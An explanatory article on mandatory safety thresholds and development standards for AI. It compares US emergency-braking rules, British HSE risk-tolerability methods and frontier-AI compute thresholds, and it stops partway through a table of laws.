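# Mandatory Safety Thresholds and Development Standards for AI

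## What safety thresholds and development standards are

A safety threshold is a limit set by a rule, usually a number or a test result. A company on the wrong side of it must meet extra requirements or may not sell its product at all. A development standard is a document that sets out what a developer must do and record at each stage, from design to withdrawal. Governments have long used both for aircraft, nuclear plants, medicines and cars, and in the 2020s they began to write them for artificial intelligence.

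Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a useful example because it is ordinary and a regulator has had to set numerical requirements for it. Cameras and often radar monitor the road ahead. Software, which in most current cars is a trained neural network, detects vehicles and pedestrians and estimates whether a crash is imminent. The system warns the driver, then brakes by itself if the driver does nothing or brakes too gently. It can fail by not detecting a pedestrian, or by braking hard unnecessarily when a lorry is close behind.

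To count such a system as safe enough, one could require that it never hit anything in a test, that it brake better than a person would, that deaths stay under some figure, or that its engineers work carefully. A system could meet one of these requirements and fail another. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, had to choose among them when it wrote a binding rule in 2024.

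### Hazard, harm and risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for committees drafting safety standards. Harm is injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as sudden braking on a clear road. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people face the hazard, how often the hazardous event then occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

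Some invented numbers show how these parts multiply. Suppose a car crosses a steel road plate 100 times a year with another car close behind. The software mistakes the plate for an obstacle once in 10,000 crossings, and the following driver fails to stop in one of 20 such cases. That gives 100 × 1/10,000 × 1/20 = 0.0005 crashes per car per year, too low a rate for an individual owner to notice. Across ten million cars, that is 5,000 crashes a year. A full statement of risk would also include how many of those crashes injure or kill.

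If a second sensor then cuts false braking tenfold, 500 crashes a year remain. These are the residual risk, the risk left after safety measures are in place. The manufacturer could eliminate it only by removing the automatic braking, which would bring back the crashes that the braking prevents. ISO/IEC therefore define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". This definition is sensible but a little circular, because it establishes that there is a limit but not how a regulator should find it. The ISO/IEC guide also advises against the word "safe" where it adds nothing (a "protective helmet", not a "safety helmet"), because readers tend to take it as a promise of no risk. The amount of residual risk that a regulator or company is prepared to accept is its risk tolerance.

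The British product-safety regulator OPSS keeps its own lexicon because several definitions of risk, hazard and harm are in use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that ISO 31000, a widely used management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. A narrower definition, based on harms such as injury and property damage, works better for setting safety limits, but it misses some harms that matter for AI, such as software unfairly refusing someone a loan. The paper reports serious difficulties in translating harms to fundamental rights into the terms of risk management.

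### Who must comply, and how safe the product must be

The American braking rule is *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. It applies to passenger cars, and to trucks, buses and other multipurpose vehicles with a weight rating of up to 4,536 kg (10,000 pounds). This weight limit is a scope threshold. It determines whether the rule applies to a vehicle and doesn't measure how well the vehicle brakes. The rule also limits false braking. When a car encounters a steel plate on the test track, the system must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, to whatever the driver's own braking produces. This limit is an acceptance threshold, because a car that exceeds it fails the test.

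The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in which developers count training compute. Exceeding this threshold places extra duties on the provider but does not bar the model from sale, and being below it does not mean a model has passed a safety test. The term "systemic risk" makes the threshold easier to mistake for a safety limit, because it suggests that somebody has measured a danger and found it too high. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing laws that use compute thresholds and found that the threshold triggers obligations in each of them.

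*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a good reason for keeping compute in that role. Compute only roughly predicts what a model can do, which in turn only roughly predicts the harm the model might cause. The paper concludes that compute can pick out models for closer scrutiny but should not decide whether a risky activity goes ahead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, also treat compute as at best a first filter.

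Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Koessler and colleagues observe that OpenAI's 2023 safety policy used the term "risk thresholds" for limits that described model capabilities. They also note that some scholars use the same term for the boundaries between the AI Act's categories, which involve neither probability nor severity. When a "threshold" appears in an AI policy, it helps to check what happens to a system that crosses it.

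### Four ways to state the limit

An acceptance threshold can be a risk, a capability, a test score, or a comparison. Any of the four could be used for the braking system, and different cars would pass under each.

A risk threshold limits the harm directly. For AEB, it might allow at most one death from unwarranted braking per set number of billion kilometres. American aviation rules have a limit of this kind, one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. A risk threshold is the limit closest to what people care about, and the hardest to check. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the explanation it published with the rule, nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people in the United States in 2019. That is roughly one death per 1,200 crashes, a rate that can be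 measured only over years of traffic, long after the cars are sold. Standard 127 has no such limit. The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year, but this is a forecast, and carmakers would not be breaking the law if the rule saved fewer.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that capability thresholds are the most common kind in the safety policies of companies that build frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal pathogen. A company may proceed if its model can't do this, or if it can but adequate safeguards are in place. A similar rule for cars might require duplicate sensors in any car whose software can brake fully above, say, 100 km/h, because braking hard by mistake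 at high speed could cause a pile-up, while software that can only slow a car slightly in town can do little damage. The rule would be easy to apply, since engineers can check what the software is able to command, but it would take no account of how often the software errs or how closely other cars follow. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that AI companies attend mostly to whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and too little to how likely that harm is.

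NHTSA chose a performance criterion, a minimum result on a defined test. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a car approaching a stopped vehicle at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h to stop without touching it, with no help from the driver. If the driver does some of the braking, the upper limit rises to 100 km/h. The car must also avoid an adult mannequin crossing the road at up to 60 km/h, by day and in near-total darkness, and a child mannequin that emerges from behind parked cars at up to 50 km/h.

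A limit also includes the number of failures it allows. An older government test programme passed a car that succeeded in five runs out of seven, and many manufacturers wanted the same rule here. NHTSA refused and requires the car to pass every run, whether it conducts one or several. A system that avoids contact in 90 per cent of runs, each independent of the others, has a 97 per cent chance of passing under the five-in-seven rule but only a 48 per cent chance of passing all seven runs.

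The argument over pedestrians showed that a test score rests on a judgement about risk. The carmakers' trade association proposed a test that would forbid contact at speeds up to 30 km/h and, above that, allow impacts at no more than 25 km/h. It based this test on a risk threshold, since by its account these limits would keep the chance of serious injury well below 10 per cent. The agency replied that hitting a person is not acceptable at any speed. That position is clear, but it applies only on the test track, where the surface is dry and testing stops for rain and fog. By the agency's figures, about 28 per cent of fatal rear-end crashes happen when the weather is not clear.

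The last form of limit is a comparison, and how strict it is depends on the baseline. ISO/IEC allow evaluation against similar products, and European transport regulation has a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must be at least as good as the existing state of the art. A comparison with the average new car of 2023 would have set a low standard for pedestrian braking. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, told NHTSA that only 33 of the 194 systems it had rated by day, and 12 of 114 at night, avoided the mannequin in every condition. A comparison with human drivers is also difficult, because emergency braking acts when the driver has already failed to brake enough, so outperforming that driver proves little. Comparing false alarms would be fairer, but it would require knowing how often attentive people brake hard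 unnecessarily.

AI developers compare their models with various baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, their own previous model and competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if each new release only has to be about as safe as the last, the total risk can gradually rise without any single comparison showing it.

### What a development standard adds

All of these limits except the capability threshold work only if somebody can observe the outcome, in tests or in use. Tests capture false braking only partly. NHTSA tests for it in two situations, the steel plate and a gap between two parked cars, and concedes that these are far from all the situations in which software might brake unnecessarily. A trade group of suppliers objected that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific test.

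The agency therefore considered an alternative in which manufacturers would keep records showing that they had followed recognised process standards, such as ISO 26262 on functional safety and ISO 21448 on hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. Such standards regulate how a product is developed. In the general process that ISO/IEC describe, a developer identifies the likely users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, estimates the risk of each, and reduces any risk that is not tolerable. The developer first tries to change the design, then adds protective devices, and uses warnings last, because devices can fail and people can ignore warnings.

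Manufacturers disagreed about the proposal. Volkswagen said that development is the most effective stage to address false braking. Fiat Chrysler saw no need for a regulator to know how a company had built a car, as long as the car passed the tests. Consumer groups accepted records as a supplement to testing but not a replacement. The agency kept its two tests and left the records out. It said, however, that process standards applied in good faith probably lead to safer products, and that it could ask for such documents when investigating a defect.

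Process requirements depend on developers following them in good faith. A company can complete every document and still ship bad software, so meeting a process requirement is poor evidence of safety where a good test exists. Where there is no good test, it may be the best evidence available, since the process at least makes the developer look for hazards the regulator never thought of. General-purpose AI is much closer to this second case, because nobody can list all its uses in advance.

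### What makes a limit binding

Some standards are legally binding and others are voluntary. Standard 127 is law, and every light vehicle built from September 2029 must meet it, with an extra year for small manufacturers. ISO 26262 is a technical standard in the ordinary sense, a document that experts agree on and that companies follow by choice unless a contract or a law obliges them. Laws often do. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the grip of the test track to be measured by a method from ASTM, a private standards body. The EU also has harmonised standards. Once the EU has officially published the reference of a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding law, but companies can also prove compliance in another way.

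A code of practice is looser. The EU has one for the most capable general-purpose models, which companies may sign and use to show that they meet their legal duties. Companies that do not sign have the same duties and must show compliance by other means. No one outside a company can enforce its policy unless a law or contract allows it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but each company writes its own thresholds and can change them. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in those four sectors, whereas AI relied mainly on developers governing themselves.

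A voluntary pledge by carmakers put automatic emergency braking (AEB) into cars years before the law would have, but it set a low standard. In 2016, 20 carmakers pledged to fit AEB to at least 95 per cent of their light vehicles, and they have now met the last deadline, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Most deaths and injuries occur above those speeds, which was one of NHTSA's reasons for wanting a law.

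The law has yet to take effect. In 2024 the agency pointed to a 2023 model that could already meet the no-contact requirement. In November 2026, it announced a proposal in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* to move the main deadline to 2031, because 2025 models still struggled at high speed and in low light. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that a safety group called this "an unnecessary delay". Legal limits can therefore change too, but the agency must first publish its reasons and take comments, while a company revising its own policy does not have to do either.

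Standard 127 also leaves things out. It contains no figure for tolerable deaths and no duties during development, so nearly everything depends on the track tests. A fuller set of rules for an AI system involves six tasks:

1. Accept a level of risk.
2. Define which systems and companies the rules cover.
3. State the limit in a form that somebody can check.
4. Set the developer's duties at each stage, from design to withdrawal.
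5. Test whether the system meets the limit.
6. Enforce the limit when it does not.

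## How much risk to accept

Somebody has to decide how much residual risk to accept, and regulators of chemical plants, reactors and railways have done so for decades. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has explained its reasoning at length.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes three starting points for regulators: give everyone a right to some minimum protection, weigh the cost of each safety measure against its benefit, or demand the best available technology. HSE thought none of them works everywhere. A right to protection can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Cost-benefit analysis sets no upper limit on the risk one person may have to bear. A best-technology rule would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

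### Limits on one person's risk

HSE combined the three principles by sorting risks into bands. In the top band, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in rare cases. In the bottom band, it is "broadly acceptable", and HSE usually asks for little more. In between, people tolerate the risk for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided the risk stays as low as is reasonably practicable.

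For workers, the top band starts at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. For the public it starts at 1 in 10,000, because other people impose the risk on them. For both groups, a risk below 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable. HSE justifies that figure by comparing it with the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime. An extra 1 in a million is one ten-thousandth of that. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, applies the same framework to reactors.

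The upper limits matter less than their prominence suggests. HSE says they "rarely bite" because they came from the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999/2000 about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, about a twentieth of the limit. A low average can also hide a much higher risk to some people. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, which is broadly acceptable by HSE's figure, but HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, putting their tenants at much greater risk. It calls its numbers guidelines and warns against using them as rigid benchmarks. The safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry often gets them wrong.

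### Costs, benefits and comparisons

Most decisions fall in the middle band, where the rule is to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, reduces this to asking the operator what more it could do and why it hasn't done it. Cost is a valid reason for not doing more only if it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

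Suppose a valve would prevent one death per century and last 20 years. It would prevent 0.2 deaths on average, worth £330,000 at HSE's 2008 figure of £1.65 million per death avoided. If the valve cost £500,000, the company could refuse to fit it under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but might have to fit it under ALARP. The guidance mentions a multiplier of up to 10 for risks close to the intolerable limit. With a multiplier of 10, the company would have to pay up to £3.3 million for the valve. Koessler and colleagues report that critics of ALARP call it vague and say it stifles innovation.

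A regulator can also weigh the costs and benefits of a whole industry. Maritime regulators used company revenue as a measure of benefit, estimated aviation's revenue for each death it causes, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue would miss benefits such as scientific advances.

Regulators can also set the acceptable level of risk by comparing a new technology with an existing one, as American nuclear regulators did in 1983 when they compared reactors with coal plants. This method avoids putting a price on life, but the existing technology may itself be too dangerous, and it isn't obvious what a general-purpose AI model should be compared with.

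The four industries that Behrens and Özcan compared with AI mix these methods in different ways. American nuclear operators must show that core damage would occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million. Food regulators limit the dose of substances such as pesticide residues. Drug regulators mostly ask whether the benefits to the patient outweigh the side effects. Aviation regulators combine their limit on catastrophic failures with detailed design rules. In all four industries, regulators keep checking after the product is in use.

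Medicine is probably the weakest of these models for frontier AI. A patient who takes a drug gets the benefit as well as the risk, and can usually refuse it. People who might die in an AI-assisted attack can't refuse the risk, much like people who live near a chemical plant.

### Accidents that kill many people

A limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people die at once. If a plant exposed each of its 1,000 neighbours to a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, it would meet the limit whether its accidents would kill them one at a time or all together. Regulators address this with an F-N curve, which plots a number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people on the vertical axis. The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and a plant whose curve rises above the line is intolerable.

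HSE fixed one point on that line by proposing that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. (California's law on frontier AI also uses a figure of 50 people in its definition of catastrophic risk.) HSE took the point from a political decision about Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to residents, and ministers judged that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not be valid even for burst dams or crowds in stadiums.

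To set a limit for a larger accident, the regulator has to choose how steeply the tolerated frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. If it falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills 1,000 people rather than 50 may happen one-twentieth as often, or once in 100,000 years. HSE's guidance for chemical sites assumed a proportional rule of this kind. If the frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths, the larger accident may happen only 1/400 as often, or once in 2 million years. Dutch nuclear regulators use a square rule, starting from 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths.

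On the proportional line, 50 deaths every 5,000 years and 1,000 deaths every 100,000 years both average 0.01 deaths per year. Under a square rule, 1,000 deaths in one disaster therefore count as worse than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. Many people feel this way, and a disaster can damage a society in ways that separate deaths do not. But a regulator who follows this feeling will spend money on preventing disasters when the same money could have saved more lives elsewhere. In its guidance, HSE noted that researchers had questioned such explicit aversion to large accidents, and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead.

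Regulators have not agreed on how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The frequency considered unacceptable was 1 in 10,000 a year under British rules for transporting dangerous substances and 1 in a billion a year under Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, though they apply to different activities.

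### An allowance for each AI developer

Suppose a government adopted HSE's point as its limit for AI accidents and attacks, and ten companies were developing frontier models. It could divide the allowance equally among them:

| Annual limit | Falls in proportion to deaths | Falls with the square of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or more, whole industry | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 deaths or more, whole industry | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
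| 1,000 deaths or more, each of ten developers | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20 million |

Everything in this table except the arithmetic depends on value judgements, including whether the risk ministers tolerated at Canvey Island is a fair precedent for AI, which slope to use, and whether to divide the limit among ten developers. HSE applies its limit separately to each industrial activity, such as all the chemical units that one company runs on one site. If 100 sites were each just within the limit, Britain could expect an accident with 50 deaths every 50 years. Under that approach, each AI developer would be allowed the full 1 in 100,000. Dividing the limit treats AI development as a single activity. This protects the public better, but every developer's limit tightens when an eleventh company enters the market. Equal shares also favour small developers over one whose model serves a billion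 people.

The government would then have to decide what counts towards the allowance. If it set separate limits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, each would have to be stricter than the total. American rocket-launch rules used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, until the regulator replaced these with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000. The government would also have to choose the period the allowance covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit the business cycle, but point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would then fall outside that period.

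Developers could also argue over the baseline. If a competitor would have released a similar model anyway, a company can say its own model added no risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

### The case for and against risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds, which limit the harm itself, is that they are the best way to make a company's decisions match what society is prepared to accept. Much of the harm from a frontier model would fall on outsiders rather than on the company that released it, and limits on compute or capabilities may catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Risk thresholds also let a regulator be equally strict about cyberattacks and biological weapons by measuring both in the same unit, such as expected deaths, whereas two capability thresholds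 may permit very different levels of risk without anyone noticing. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would provide this second benefit.

A limit ties a risk estimate to a decision, so a company can't produce the estimate and then ignore it. Because the company or regulator sets the limit in advance, the company also can't look at a finished model and decide that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. A risk threshold also leaves developers free to find the cheapest and best safeguards, which is useful while the technology is changing quickly. But regulators then need enough expertise to check each company's estimate.

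The strongest of the four objections the paper considers is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and scientists have a poor understanding of how the models work and why they fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. The paper argues that better methods and records of near misses would help, but accepts that unreliable estimates are the main limitation for now.

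Another objection is that AI is like electricity, and a developer can't foresee all its uses or take responsibility for them. Koessler and colleagues answer that courts face the same difficulty and solve it by deciding which consequences count. A regulator could restrict the limit to single events that cause large-scale harm, especially where no other company stands between the developer and the victims.

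Risk thresholds also give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. This partly undoes the benefit of fixing the limit in advance, because a company can still adjust the estimate. The paper suggests bringing in outside assessors and splitting the estimate between them. One assessor might judge how much a model helps someone obtain a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it, so that neither controls the final figure.

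The remaining objection is that people disagree about the value of a life, the interests of future generations and how cautious to be. The authors reply that companies already settle these questions implicitly whenever they release a model. That seems right, and it is a good reason to debate these questions in public.

The paper recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to proceed. To set a capability threshold, a company builds a risk model that traces each step from a capability to a harm. It then looks for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed its threshold. Until risk estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

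An invented example shows how hard that connection is to make. Suppose that five groups a year try to make a pathogen that could kill 1,000 people, and that each has a one in ten chance of getting past the model's safeguards. To stay within the table's allowance of 1 in a million, the model may raise a group's chance of success by at most two in a million (5 × 1/10 × 2/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000). No experiment with volunteers could detect an effect that small. The company would have to set its capability threshold by judgement, which would make the unreliability of the risk estimate less visible but would not remove it. The approach should work better for frequent, smaller harms such as fraud, where there are enough cases to count.

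### What specialists think

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reported the views of 166 specialists on these questions. In autumn 2024, the team, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford, invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). All questions were optional, and answers per statement fell from about 160 at the start to about 113 at the end.

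Respondents wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions about releasing a model (1.22), but were neutral (0.00) on a strict rule against releasing models that exceed them. They agreed that reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking (1.23), and agreed more strongly that companies may play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44). These views are close to Koessler and colleagues' position, although Schuett co-wrote both papers and the questionnaire drew on the earlier one. Respondents gave weaker support to using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds (0.56). On a closely related statement, private-sector respondents were slightly negative (−0.08) and the others were positive (0.70).

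The survey gives little help with choosing a risk threshold. Expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) received almost equal, lukewarm support as ways to justify one. Respondents were neutral about relying on the risks that people accept in everyday life, and they tended to agree that limits from other industries may not apply to AI (0.82). The questionnaire had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, so the results may overstate support for them.

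### Numbers for extreme risks

The best-known proposal on the risk that AI could kill everyone comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reasoned that if society accepts a 1 in 10 million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown, it should accept at most a 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion chance of extinction. He concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The same article reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent, Elon Musk at 20 per cent and Sundar Pichai of Google at 10 per cent.

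Russell's starting point is much stricter than the American rule that Behrens and Özcan describe, which allows core damage up to once in 10,000 reactor-years. Applied to the American figure, his reasoning would give an extinction limit of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. But he treats extinction as only 10 to 100 times less tolerable than a meltdown, although it would kill vastly more people. His multiple fits an annual risk of about 1 in 1,000, which is roughly a 10 per cent chance spread over a century. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe often don't state a period, and a regulator can't compare them with an annual limit without one.

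HSE's methods give very different limits for extinction risk. If everyone dies, each person's risk of death equals the chance of the event. The individual limit for the public would therefore permit a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year. Extending the proportional F-N line to eight billion deaths gives a limit of 1 in 800 billion, which is at least 800 times stricter than Russell's proposal. Neither method was meant for this purpose. The individual limit ignores the number of victims, and the F-N line comes from a few chemical plants on the Thames.

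According to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent system. He does not propose a limit on that probability. The constant is named after Arthur Compton, who estimated the chance that the first atomic bomb test would set off a runaway reaction at less than one in three million. Tegmark hopes that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for global safety rules.

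The obvious objection is that an event without precedent has no reliable probability. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the highest estimate of the probability of doom is 99.99 per cent, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These estimates may also refer to different outcomes, since some people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds that inside a laboratory, "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Comparing such a figure with a reactor limit treats a degree of belief as an engineering calculation.

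One reply is that reactor limits also go beyond experience. Nobody has run reactors for a million years to see how often they release radioactivity, so engineers calculate the frequency from the recorded failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. This reply is only partly convincing, because nobody has comparable records for the steps that would lead to an AI catastrophe.

A better reply is that a rough estimate may be enough. An estimated annual risk of 1 in 1,000 exceeds all but the most permissive limits in this section, and even if the estimate were 100 times too high, the risk would still be far above Russell's limit. The exact limit then hardly matters, and the dispute is about whether the estimates are credible at all, which LeCun would deny.

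Regulators can also act without a good estimate. HSE says that where uncertainty is high and the harm could be irreversible, it focuses more on the consequences and requires stricter measures, and that it considers a ban where the benefits can't justify the risk. A rule might also require the developer to prove that the risk is low enough. But no developer could now demonstrate a risk below 1 in 100 million a year, so Russell's limit would amount to a ban on the systems it covered. He may accept that, since he signed a letter in October 2025 that called for a ban. Others should recognise that adopting his limit means deciding to stop, at least until the science improves.

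### Who may choose the number

Developers have the weakest claim to set the limit, because they profit from the activity while others bear much of the risk. Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey rejected leaving the decision to companies alone more firmly than any other statement (−1.43). Behrens and Özcan call the self-governance they found among AI companies in 2024 an "inversion" of the normal practice, which requires a company to prove that it meets the government's limit. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, reports Russell's warning that technology executives are gambling with human extinction. Developers still have to take part in setting the limit, because they know the most about their own models.

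Koessler and colleagues prefer that regulators set the limit, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. A regulator can also compare risks across companies and revise a limit as evidence comes in. But expertise in measuring a risk doesn't entitle anyone to decide how much of it other people should bear. Survey respondents were mildly against leaving the limit to governments alone (−0.42), and preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They were less supportive of input from the general public (0.66), and some doubted the public knows enough to contribute.

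British experience suggests that the public can contribute without technical knowledge. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He told HSE to publish guidelines so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond, and HSE wrote its original framework as a result. Public opinion can also outweigh accident statistics. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, HSE's parent commission consulted on licensing adventure centres, even though few people had died at them before. Respondents wanted the licences, and the government introduced them.

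The most defensible arrangement is for a legislature, after public consultation, to choose the tolerable level of harm and how much worse to treat a disaster than the same number of separate deaths, since these are value judgements that voters should be able to reverse. A regulator would turn these choices into limits and check the risk estimates, and developers would supply the evidence. Russell has asked for something similar, telling NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

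A national parliament can represent the residents of Canvey Island, but most of the people an engineered disease or a cyberattack could kill live in other countries and have no vote on the limit. For this reason, Behrens and Özcan want governments to agree internationally on the acceptable level of risk. International bodies set common standards for nuclear power and aviation, but each country still decides much of the detail. The French limit on reactor core damage, for example, is ten times stricter than the American one.

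## Which AI systems a rule covers

A limit on risk protects people only from the systems it covers, but a rule that covered all AI would make the regulator deal with spam filters and chess programs as well as models that might help somebody build a weapon. Lawmakers have narrowed their rules based on a system's purpose, the computing power used to train it, the size of the company, or the number of users. Some also let an authority designate individual models. Most recent laws combine several of these tests.

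### Lists of uses

An AI system can count as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act in two ways, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). It can serve as a safety component of a regulated product, or it can have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness or marking exams. The duties for these listed uses begin in December 2027.

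A list of high-risk uses covers small systems that do serious harm. A program that ranks job applicants may need less than a millionth of the computing power of a frontier model and still shut thousands of people out of work. But a list can also cover trivial tools, such as software that only converts CVs into a standard format. The EU AI Act therefore exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people.

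The method works badly for a model with no particular purpose. The list depends on what the provider intends the system for, so it misses unintended uses, such as designing pathogens with a chatbot. The Parliament and the Council, which represents EU governments, added a separate chapter for general-purpose models. New uses also appear after the law is passed, so the European Commission (2025) can amend the list and must review it every year.

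### Estimating training compute

For general-purpose models, most legislators chose training compute. Developers can estimate it from two numbers. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. The other is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations. That makes six in all:

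compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on 12 per cent more data takes 1.008 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below the American one of 10²⁶.

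The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many models are a fraction of the total. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time. The active parameters give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using the total by mistake would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put the model far above the threshold.

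Engineers can also estimate compute from the hardware. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 26 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the chips do useful work 40 per cent of the time. The total is again about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. At 45 per cent, it is just over 10²⁵, so two engineers who estimate this share differently in good faith could put the same model on opposite sides of the threshold.

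### The current figures

The figure of 10²⁶ entered American policy in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above that size to the government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the higher figure.

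California acted first, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to resemble the California law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with a similar act (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

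The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would write a threshold of 10²⁶ into federal law. Its sponsors introduced the bill in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to committee. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would also bar states from imposing new duties of this kind, in a clause aimed at the three state laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves its threshold to a government decree.

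| Law | Compute test for the model | Size test for the company | Who can change the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | None | European Commission |
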